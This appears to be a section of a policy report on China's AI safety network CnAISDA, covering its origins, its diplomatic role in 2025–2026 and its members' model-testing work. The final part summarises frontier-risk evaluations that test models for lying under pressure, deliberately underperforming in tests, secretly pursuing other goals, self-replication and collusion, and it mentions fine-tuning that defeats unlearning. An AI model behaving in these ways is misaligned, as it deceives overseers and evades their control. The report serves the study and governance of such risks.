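The argument that China acted in haste begins with its absence from the foreign institutes' network. Shortly before that network first met in November 2024, Fu Ying's centre, CISS, published *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024). The paper predicted that the meeting would split AI governance into camps, and that Western testing standards would become the rules inside the alliance and a technical barrier to everyone else. It described a "core circle" of countries that would share technology and an "outer circle" that would face stricter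 scrutiny. People close to CnAISDA therefore had a clear reason to want a seat in the network, and the Paris summit gave them a date to aim for.

The association's half-finished, English-only website suggests that China set up the association in a hurry and for a foreign audience. A coalition of existing bodies needs little more than its members' agreement, whereas a new agency needs staff positions, a budget and a place within a ministry.

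Yet a government in a hurry could even more simply have named one existing organisation as China's counterpart, which would have taken a single announcement. Elmgren and Guest thought that CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could already speak with some authority about Chinese safety evaluations. Presumably the government was deterred by how the other organisations would react, so speed can explain the choice of a network only in combination with the rivalry between them. The argument from speed also fits the dates badly, because the name was in use in September, well before the San Francisco meeting, and the founders could have launched then if speed had been their main concern.

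If the network was a hasty stopgap for the Paris summit, one would also expect it to have been developed further afterwards. There is no sign of this in Tsinghua's July 2026 report, which Zhao wrote.

### Open options and intact territory

Singer and colleagues also think the design gives the Party flexibility over regulation. CnAISDA can talk to foreigners about catastrophic risk without placing any requirements on Chinese developers, and no single body has become the national authority on frontier AI. The Party had called for a system of supervision at the Third Plenum, but AI Frontiers described CnAISDA, which appeared seven months later, as more of an engagement platform.

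China's leadership could tighten its control of frontier models through existing rules, without any institute. *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers already have to assess the safety of their own models when they enter them in the government's algorithm registry, and that regulators could ask for tests on biological weapons too if they became worried about them.

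All this explains why CnAISDA has no powers, but not why it is a network. The British and American institutes cannot regulate either, yet they are standalone. China could also have kept every regulatory option open by setting up a separate testing body with no authority over companies.

Competition between ministries better explains why China chose a network. A standalone institute usually has to sit under a ministry, which gives that ministry a claim to AI safety. In September 2024, the internet regulator and the industry ministry already had such claims. On 9 September, six days after Beijing-AISI's launch, TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework at a forum of the internet regulator. Concordia AI notes that the framework covers misuse in biological weapons and cyberattacks and the possibility that AI becomes uncontrollable, though its technical measures mostly do not address these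 risks. CAICT, under the industry ministry, was testing models. A national institute under either authority would have competed with the other.

No public evidence shows that any ministry objected to an institute. Elmgren and Guest wrote only that manoeuvring over its location, staff and goals "may be happening" inside the party-state. CnAISDA includes two of the industry ministry's think tanks and no organisation from the internet regulator, but the reason is unclear. The regulator may have lost a dispute over the institute, or it may have had no interest in a body for talking to foreigners.

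### Copying Canada, France and India

The copying explanation is the easiest to test, because it depends on dates. Singer and colleagues write that CnAISDA "follows the approach" of these countries' institutes. That is a comment on structure. As an account of where the idea came from, it runs into trouble:

- June 2024: Zeng announces the "Chinese AI Safety Network".
- September 2024: the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" appears on Zeng's slide.
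- November 2024: Canada launches its institute.
- 30 and 31 January 2025: India and France announce theirs.
- By 6 February 2025: CnAISDA's website is online.

India and France were almost certainly not models for the basic idea, since the Chinese name was about four months old when they made their announcements. Canada's launch was earlier but still came about two months after the slide. Chinese experts might have heard about the Canadian plans in private, and the final list of members could date from after the Canadian launch, but neither possibility can explain why the name was already in use.

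Elmgren and Guest thought that Beijing would want any Chinese institute to look like a distinctly Chinese contribution, because following a trend set by Britain and the United States would conflict with its ambition to lead. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, Xue Lan said at the Paris launch that the association had been formed to implement China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

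Foreign examples may still have been useful after the founders chose a network. The document that CnAISDA circulated in Paris opens by noting that other countries have created AI safety organisations. The English version calls these "institutes and associations", while the Chinese version, which Singer and colleagues reprint, lists safety research institutes, safety research *networks* and other forms. By February 2025 three countries had something similar, which made it easier to present a network as a normal kind of AISI.

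### Experts using what they had

CnAISDA may have become a network because of who built it. Singer and colleagues describe Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as policy entrepreneurs, a political science term for people who push an idea until officials are ready to adopt it. Such people can call for an agency but cannot appropriate money or create civil service posts. But they can offer the institutes they already run, which requires only the government's consent.

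The Paris launch fits this explanation well, since Xue's institute and the Yao-linked Qi Zhi Institute ran it. Qi Zhi's place among the founders is hard to explain otherwise. It is far less prominent than Tsinghua or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and IAPS did not include it among its five most promising counterparts. A ministry choosing China's leading safety organisations itself might well have overlooked it.

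The guest list at the Paris launch also suggests that the Chinese government did not regard CnAISDA as its own creation. The distinguished attendees named in Tsinghua's report on the launch are mostly scholars, and the closest to a government figure is the head of a laboratory at the industry ministry. If the government had seen CnAISDA as its own, it would probably have sent someone more senior, since Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was already in Paris as Xi Jinping's special envoy, with what the newsletter Geopolitechs described as a low-key delegation.

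Two facts fit less well with the idea that the founders brought in whatever institutions they ran. CCID, the industry ministry's second think tank, is a member but has no obvious tie to any of the leading experts. Zeng also came in through his old institute rather than his new one, Beijing-AISI. Somebody other than the experts seems to have had a say in the membership.

Zeng's speech of September 2024 also suggests that the experts wanted more than a network. He had asked for laboratories and evaluation centres as well. The network, the cheapest item on his list, became CnAISDA.

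### Bargaining among agencies

The theory of fragmented authoritarianism helps combine rivalry, territory and expert initiative into one explanation. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg developed it in *Policy Making in China* (1988), largely from studies of energy projects such as the Three Gorges Dam. They argued that authority in China is concentrated at the very top and divided below it. Ministries and provinces have the same rank, and bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders, so a project involving several of them can go ahead only if they agree or a top leader intervenes. Since top leaders have little time, agencies spend months or years bargaining, and the result is often vague enough for all of them to accept.

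Beijing and Shanghai both have provincial status, so neither city could overrule the other, and the industry ministry could not overrule either. Without a decision from above, any plan for a national institute needed the consent of bodies that wanted the role for themselves. A network with no director and no budget is a likely result of such a negotiation. The theory can also explain the long silence, since agreeing on a name in September would have left the harder questions of membership and hosting open. CCID's seat could have been a concession to the industry ministry, though this is a guess.

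The original theory barely covered scholars. In a 2009 article, "Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0", the political scientist Andrew Mertha used disputes over dams to argue that divisions between agencies also create openings for outsiders, including journalists, activists and officials on the margins of a decision. His argument could also apply to Yao and his colleagues, who had a proposal ready when no ministry was able to impose one.

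The theory may fit China less well than it did in the 1980s, because Xi Jinping has moved many decisions into Party commissions that can overrule ministries. It also fits somewhat too many outcomes. If the industry ministry had won outright and created a standalone institute, that could have been called a result of bargaining too. The theory is still useful in predicting that the institutional form should change quickly once the top leadership takes a firm position.

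China's leadership has recently overridden ministries' claims to territory. In 2023, it created the National Data Administration, a new agency under the National Development and Reform Commission, and gave it some duties that had belonged to the internet regulator. The rivalry over AI safety was decisive only because nobody at the top cared enough to end it, or because somebody preferred to leave things as they were.

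### A decision, or the lack of one

Those two possibilities correspond to two published readings of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues see a deliberate design that let the government gain a voice abroad while keeping its freedom at home. In their view, even the ambiguity of CnAISDA's official status was intentional. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose author attended several of the side events in Paris, suggested that the loose form might simply show that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not yet fully decided on its approach. It described CnAISDA as "not even a concrete organization" and doubted that the network would matter much without an agenda, authority and resources.

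The two readings overlap, because Geopolitechs added that the government might prefer the status quo for now, in which case it is undecided but delaying on purpose. Still, if the network is a considered design, foreign institutes can expect it to last and should invest in the relationship. If it is a placeholder, a new agency could replace it as soon as the leadership decides.

The argument that China chose a network deliberately relies heavily on the network's benefits. The network gives the Party flexibility, but this does not show that anyone chose it for that reason, because a stalemate between Beijing, Shanghai and the ministries would have produced the same flexibility by accident. However, the early use of the name is evidence against a purely accidental origin, since somebody had the idea of a network by September 2024 and the founders kept to it.

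The best evidence would be an approval document showing which office gave consent and when, and whether anyone had proposed a standalone institute and been turned down. Participants' accounts would also help, especially from staff at the Shanghai laboratory or Beijing-AISI, who have less reason than CnAISDA's founders to describe the outcome as planned.

Failing that, the network's development offers some evidence. A government that had deliberately chosen a network would have reason to make it work, with a charter, a small secretariat and a way for new members to join. By July 2026 none of these was visible, and the membership had not changed. Beijing-AISI was still working separately, which does not fit well with a design meant to bring everyone together. So far, this record favours Geopolitechs's account, but only weakly, because a government that wanted only a channel for talking to foreigners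 would have had little reason to add anything.

How the leadership acts on the Third Plenum clause could be better evidence of why China chose a network. If it builds the supervision system the clause calls for and gives CnAISDA a defined role, the network will look like the first stage of a plan. If it gives the work to a new agency or an existing regulator and leaves CnAISDA with only the conferences, the network was probably a way to put off the choice.

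## Whether a network can speak for a country abroad

Every account of CnAISDA agrees that its main job is to deal with foreigners, so it is fairest to judge the design by how well the association does that. Singer and colleagues thought the association could be useful as a "docking point" for foreign institutes even if it did not improve China's ability to test models.

A good counterpart needs both its own government and the foreign one to accept it as the body to talk to. It needs enough technical knowledge to discuss more than general statements about safety. It also needs authority to commit its government, though how much depends on the purpose. Two institutes that want to test a model together only have to promise their own staff and computers, whereas an agreement on which models are too dangerous to release would need someone with power over developers. CnAISDA cannot promise even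 staff and computers by itself, because they belong to its members.

### Six proposals from Paris

The document that CnAISDA circulated at its launch in February 2025 is the closest thing it has to a foreign policy. Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese. It contains six proposals:

- a global framework for AI safety, with the United Nations as the central place for consultation and national safety institutes leading dialogue on common risks
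- joint action against disinformation, and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised crime
- scientific agreement on risks and red lines, with early-warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks
- more sharing of information about standards, regulation and research among scientists, companies and governments
- international research networks on AI security, and expert panels to identify and assess global risks
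- help for developing countries, including infrastructure and platforms for safety testing

China usually prefers to discuss such matters at the UN, so giving safety institutes a place beside it was a concession. The proposal for a global framework also has a surprisingly strong aim, which is to enable the world to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. Many of China's best models are open-weight, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Fu Ying defended open models in her newspaper article the same week, conceding that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

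The English version has "early warning thresholds", but the Chinese version has only *yujing* ("early warning"). Evaluators can test a model against a threshold, but a general promise to give warning doesn't specify when anyone would have to act. Foreign partners should probably not rely much on the word "thresholds".

None of the six proposals commits CnAISDA or its members to anything. The proposals encourage, support and call on others, mostly governments. Founding documents are often like this, but this one contains no offer to foreign institutes, such as a joint test by a certain date.

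### From Paris to Delhi and Shanghai

Singer and colleagues expected the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025 to give an early sign of CnAISDA's standing. Chinese companies restated their safety commitments there, but the most important announcement for China's representation abroad came from Premier Li Qiang, who proposed a new global organisation for AI cooperation (Global Times, 2025).

At the next AI summit, in Delhi in February 2026, China had a smaller delegation than in Paris and made fewer speeches and announcements, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation.

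Tsinghua also sent experts to Delhi, according to *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), a report by Xue Lan's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG. One of the institute's vice deans was the Chinese expert in a working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, and took part in several rounds of preparatory talks. An assistant researcher joined the delegation as an expert and attended an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety. The report presents him as a Tsinghua researcher and does not mention CnAISDA, even though the association's own host sent him to exactly the kind of meeting CnAISDA was made for.

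IAPS suggests that the delegation may have been small because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. The agenda may also have mattered, since the summit's declaration left out frontier AI. Neither explains why the association's name was missing. The simplest explanation is that Tsinghua's researchers do not need the association's name to be invited.

The clearest evidence that CnAISDA has been active since its launch is a closed-door evening dialogue on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, which it held on 18 July 2026 during WAIC in Shanghai. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, the co-hosts were three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank that works on how China presents itself abroad. More than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands,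 the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies.

Andrew Yao opened the evening by naming three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that safety depends on open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. After presentations that included new safety benchmarks, participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role AI safety research institutions should have.

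The guest list is good evidence that foreigners will come when CnAISDA invites them, which is a form of recognition. It is weaker evidence that other safety institutes treat CnAISDA as their counterpart. The institute's report names no foreign AISI among the guests, and a member of a British delegation to a large technology conference may not be from the British institute. The report also lists no agreement, joint project or next meeting.

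Foreigners could meet some of the same people at a separate safety forum that Concordia AI ran at the Shanghai conference. AI Safety in China lists Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen among the speakers, along with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report.

### Outside the institutes' network

Membership of the international network of AI safety institutes would be the most obvious form of recognition, but China is not a member. The network grew out of a statement that ten countries and the European Union, but not China, signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. When the network first met in San Francisco that November, its members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

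The United States, which chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, was unlikely to invite China, its main rival, and the launch of CnAISDA three months later did not change that.

The United States had committed $11 million to the network, including $3.8 million through the US Agency for International Development, which Singer and colleagues describe as "largely gutted" by mid-2025. In December 2025, the members, still the original ten, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name fits CnAISDA less well than the old one, because the association does no measuring or evaluating of its own.

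There is no public sign that China has asked to join the network, or that its position has changed much. CnAISDA promised in July 2026 to strengthen exchanges with safety institutions around the world, but it could do that through bilateral contacts. Some Chinese experts would probably object to joining on the existing terms. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 collection of views from AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks for assessing risk that the United States alone had defined. Joining the network now would come close to that, because China would have to accept methods that others had already developed. Cai's view is not official policy, however.

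Foreign institutes can work with individual Chinese organisations without going through a coalition, and some have. The British institute has approached several, and Singapore has worked with BAAI, the Beijing laboratory, on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. According to the Asia Society, however, American officials had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community by mid-2026, even at international meetings where both were present.

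### One member on the Entity List

In March 2025, about six weeks after the launch in Paris, the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List. It accused BAAI of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. (The Asia Society attributes the listing to the Biden administration, but Donald Trump had been president for two months by then.)

Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation anything that American export rules cover, including software and unpublished technical information, and officials normally refuse to grant one. The rules do not forbid meetings or cover published research. An American evaluator could therefore discuss a published benchmark with BAAI, but might need a licence to give it an unpublished test suite or the weights of a closed model. Two institutes would want to exchange such material in a serious joint evaluation.

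CnAISDA itself is not on the list, and BAAI's listing does not extend to Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But anything a foreign partner gives the network may reach BAAI, and the partner's lawyers have to assume it will. CnAISDA has no staff of its own, so it cannot receive material and keep it from one member. The cautious choice for an American institute is to share only what is already public, or to deal directly with another member.

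A standalone institute could work around a US listing more easily. If one of its contractors were listed, the institute could leave that contractor out of a joint project and do the work itself. CnAISDA could try something similar, but it would have to exclude a founder that does some of China's best-known work on AI safety. Washington could also list other members of the eight-member coalition.

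### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In September 2025, two months after Li Qiang's speech, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new global organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It argued that the internet regulator would keep its own system at home and let the organisation represent China and its allies abroad.

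Xi Jinping promoted the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, when details were still sparse, according to AI Safety in China. Chen Jiachang did not mention the proposal in his Delhi speech. China Daily's *China accelerates establishment of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the government was speeding up the work.

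Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the agreement creates an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the other founders. None of these eight countries belongs to the international network of institutes.

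Taken literally, the prediction was wrong, because CnAISDA held its dialogue in the same city two days after the signing, and its hosts still described it as representing China. The prediction also confused representing a group of states with representing one country. An organisation of 29 states has to speak for all of them, so it cannot be the Chinese counterpart of the British institute.

Geopolitechs was more accurate about the shift in political weight. The new organisation has a treaty, a headquarters and a foreign minister's signature, and the UN secretary-general came to the ceremony. Eighteen months after its launch, CnAISDA had none of these. The last of its six proposals, on helping developing countries, now looks more like work for the new organisation. At WAIC the day after the signing, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and help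 with weather warnings in 30 countries.

For now, the two bodies seem to deal with different countries. The new organisation works with governments, many of them in developing countries, while CnAISDA's known guests came mostly from countries with safety institutes. This division would probably end if the new organisation set up a strong safety committee of its own, especially one that recruited the same Tsinghua professors.

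### Who spoke for China in the talks of 2026

CnAISDA got its best chance to act as a counterpart when China and the United States resumed talks. Their only previous dialogue on AI was in Geneva in May 2024, where the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The dialogue produced little beyond a joint affirmation that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They then held no formal discussions of AI risk until 2026.

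Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Standard reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the following week that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists AI among the important issues that got only "a light touch" at the summit. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks and wanted them to stop powerful models from reaching non-state groups. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the talks were planned for September and that the Chinese foreign ministry had made no public comment since May.

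The AI talks took place alongside trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). He Lifeng is responsible for finance and trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI exchanges as part of the economic and trade consultations.

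Xi then visited the White House, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. It was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the official Chinese text, quoted next to the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the term AI.

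Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That agenda should have suited a safety institute. The leaders met on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump spoke of cooperation on super intelligence. The account does not mention testing models or an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, which Bessent announced on American television the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

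| Date | Occasion | Who spoke for China | Reported part of CnAISDA or its experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Launched at a side event |
| February 2026 | Delhi summit | Vice Minister Chen Jiachang | Tsinghua researchers attended under the university's name |
| May 2026 | Trump in Beijing | Xi Jinping; foreign ministry | None |
| 16 July 2026 | Founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization | Foreign Minister Wang Yi | None |
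| 18 July 2026 | CnAISDA's dialogue at WAIC | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and colleagues | Organiser |
| September 2026 | Talks in New York and at the White House | Vice Premier He Lifeng; Xi Jinping | None |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | Xi Jinping | None |

Ministers and leaders spoke for China whenever governments negotiated. News reports rarely list everyone in a delegation, so one of the association's experts could have been in the delegation in New York. The association's experts may also have advised it from outside, because the foreign ministry depends heavily on Tsinghua's institute, where Fu Ying is honorary dean.

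A few of their ideas did turn up in the talks. Just before the May summit, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre, published a list of narrow topics for cooperation, including technical exchanges on evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November, the governments had agreed to create the incident channel, and Bessent expected exchanges on evaluation. But these are the obvious places to start, and Cai Cuihong, whose university is not a member of CnAISDA, suggested much the same in the week Xiao's list came out.

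### The expertise–authority gap

The Asia Society attributes such arrangements to an expertise–authority gap, in which the people who can evaluate frontier models are not the people with the power to act. The society argues that the Geneva channel lapsed after the change of American president mainly because diplomats and security generalists ran it. Mistrust between the countries would limit any talks, but the gap means that even when both presidents want a result, neither has an organisation that can work out the details and carry them through.

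In the United States, the center inside NIST does the testing but can only make recommendations. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order. Bessent leads the talks and has the president's confidence, but the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and his staff is small. The National Security Agency has power and technical skill, but an intelligence agency is an awkward choice for early talks with China.

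In China, authority over AI is spread among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the police, the security services and the army. None of them specialises in evaluating frontier models. The foreign ministry conducts most AI diplomacy but cannot give orders to the others. In September 2026, more than two years after the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still urging the country to build a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). CnAISDA's members can evaluate models, but none of the network's experts has formal authority to negotiate, according to the Asia Society.

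The gap therefore exists in both countries, but it is harder to close in China. The American testers are civil servants, and the commerce secretary can send them to a meeting with instructions. CnAISDA's testers work for separate organisations with different superiors, and nobody is responsible for sending them to meetings. If Bessent's exchange on testing methods takes place, the American side can bring its center, while the Chinese side will have to choose between the association, one of its members, and an outside organisation such as Beijing-AISI.

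The Asia Society thinks the talks could force China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members with real powers, and would welcome that. It also sees Zeng Yi's inclusion in a Chinese delegation as a sign to watch for. Such a group would be a better partner for the Americans than CnAISDA is now, but it would leave the association with little to do abroad except host meetings like the one in Shanghai.

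## Technical capacity that belongs to the members

If China and the United States exchange methods for testing frontier models, as Bessent expects, the Chinese side will have plenty to describe. Almost none of it will be CnAISDA's own work. The members do the testing, under their own names, so the network's technical strength depends on how much of that work it can get when it needs it. "Capacity" can mean three things here, and each would leave different evidence:

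- Capacity the network owns is what it can direct without asking anyone. The evidence would be a payroll, a contract for computing power, or an access agreement that CnAISDA had itself signed with a developer.
- Capacity the network can call on belongs to members who have promised to lend it. The evidence would be a written agreement or, better, a case in which a member put its own work aside to test something for the network.
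- Capacity that merely exists belongs to members who have promised nothing. Their publications are enough to prove it.

There is no public sign that CnAISDA has technical capacity of its own. In October 2025, AI Frontiers judged that it was not yet set up to do significant research or evaluations itself, and no test under its name had been made public by December 2026. There is slight evidence that it can call on its members. Researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented their work at its Shanghai dialogue in July 2026, so members are at least willing to provide speakers. It is unclear whether they would also lend it twenty engineers for a month. The members themselves have considerable capacity, and the best of it is in Shanghai.

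### The Shanghai laboratory's framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which is not a CnAISDA member, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The laboratory applied it to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

The framework breaks each danger into a deployment environment (where the model runs and what it can reach), a threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and an enabling capability. For a cyberattack, the environment might be a network of hijacked computers, the source a moderately skilled criminal, and the capability a mix of security knowledge, coding and planning.

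The laboratory uses this analysis to set two thresholds. A red line is an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk falls.

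The laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers, all available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and 13 had open weights. None of the 18 models reached the red zone.

| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking challenges; carrying out an attack without human help | No model crossed the yellow line |
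| Biology and chemistry | Fixing errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge, and willingness to share it | Most models might be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose in tests | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
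| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying weights, code and software to another machine | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

The laboratory said the biological and chemical risks needed more detailed study. It also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

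In the hacking tests, a model got a task, a container running a version of Linux with security tools installed, and unrestricted internet access. It repeatedly observed the target, acted and updated its plan until it found a hidden string of text, called a flag, or failed. The tasks included CyBench, a public set of forty professional-level challenges. Separate question sets tested the models' security knowledge. The largest has 44,823 multiple-choice questions.

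To compare the models' abilities, the laboratory rescaled each benchmark score $s$ to a value between 0 and 1:

$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum are the worst and best scores among the models tested. The final capability score weights general benchmarks and benchmarks for the particular risk equally. Setting the range from the tested models is reasonable for ranking a fixed group, but it makes the scores unsuitable for tracking risk over time. If a much stronger model joins the group, the other models' scores fall even though those models haven't changed.

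The unscaled scores are more informative. On GAIA, a set of practical tasks that require web browsing and other tools, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2% and DeepSeek's R1 scored 50.3%. On a competitive programming benchmark, o4-mini scored 91.8% and Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b scored 90.8%. So in mid-2025 the best Chinese models could code about as well as the American ones tested but were weaker at longer tasks.

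### Borrowed software and ordinary access

AI Frontiers noted that the laboratory had used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, and cited a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that the risks it studied and its methods had come closer to those in Britain and the United States. The laboratory used Inspect for its two general benchmarks of agents' abilities, GAIA and a set of programming olympiad problems, and ran the other general benchmarks on OpenCompass, another open-source tool. Inspect is free to download, so its use shows that the two sides could compare some results, but not that they cooperated.

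The laboratory also had no special access to models. It tested every closed model through the developer's commercial interface, as any paying customer could, so the safeguards were already on. It ran most of the open models itself on eight Nvidia A100 chips, but it used vendors' services for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama model, probably because the chips didn't have enough memory. Eight A100s have at most 640 gigabytes in total, and DeepSeek's models have 685 billion parameters, which need 685 gigabytes even at one byte each.

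This is good evidence of skill, but it is no evidence of privileged access or of the computing power needed to test the largest models thoroughly.

### Later editions

The laboratory updated its analysis in February 2026. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five areas instead of seven. It does not cover biology and chemistry, where the first results had been least conclusive. It includes more complex hacking scenarios, tests of whether newly released models can persuade other models, and a study of how agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. It also proposes and tests countermeasures, which makes it more useful to developers.

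In July 2026, the laboratory and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of the framework. For models in the yellow zone, it relies on checking customers' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring use. None of these measures works on a model that people run on their own computers, as they can with the many leading Chinese models that are open-weight.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to version 2.0 by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, addressed this problem in November. It adds society's resilience to the original three elements, which are the environment, the threat source and the capability. A model crosses a threshold when those three together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year and not in another, depending on how well hospitals or power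 companies have protected themselves.

The advice for open-weight models is stricter than for closed ones. Because attackers can retrain an open-weight model, developers should assess it by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They conclude that auditors need full access to the weights and internal states, and that testing under malicious fine-tuning is necessary before release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks like one of the more durable defences, though a user can still supply the missing information later.

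The companion analyzes how open release changes the risks of misuse and accidents. It leaves loss of control out of that analysis, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The companion still adopts version 2.0's red and yellow lines, which include loss of control, and tells developers to suspend a release if the model crosses any red line.

### CAICT, BAAI and Tsinghua

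CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, has the broadest testing scheme among the other members. It published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark on 10 February 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #26*. The first version, from 2024, covered harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. The second adds frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, as well as the safety of agents and of AI in industries such as energy and finance.

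CAICT's published results cover much less than its benchmark does. The 2025 results covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse malicious tasks reliably. The categories that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only some of the new risks. CAICT also publishes results without naming the models, so a foreign institute can learn that a problem is common but not which developers have it.

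BAAI's record is harder to judge than those of CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues listed all three as members that had done substantial work on safety evaluation, but added that the quality of such work was sometimes unclear. Four months later, in AI Frontiers, the same three researchers named only the other two as evaluating systems for risk, and described BAAI as a convener and a hub for technical development. BAAI's red-teaming with Singapore shows it has some relevant skills.

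Tsinghua's work is more recent. The Institute for AI International Governance reports that, at the Shanghai dialogue, Andrew Yao presented his team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei, a deputy director of Yao's institute at Tsinghua, gave a separate talk on safety benchmarking. Automation would be valuable because evaluation takes a lot of expert time. But the governance institute's account omits scores and the names of the models tested, so the talks are evidence of little more than the project's existence.

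At the same event, Xu Jia of the Shanghai laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model. In software engineering, a maturity model grades an organisation's procedures from improvised to well managed. If the laboratory's version works the same way, it would help to judge whether a company handles risk competently, but not whether a particular AI model can help someone build a weapon. The laboratory's version may become a standard. In April 2026, TC260 included the assessment of "AI security capability maturity" among its priorities for the year, shortly after appointing the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, to chair its new working group on AI safety.

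### Forbidden speech and dangerous ability

Some of these tests have nothing to do with catastrophic risks. Singer and colleagues found that members' evaluations ranged from checking for outputs that might damage China's national image to testing whether a model could advise on making dangerous chemicals. The term *anquan* covers both, so the total number of "safety tests" in China is not very meaningful.

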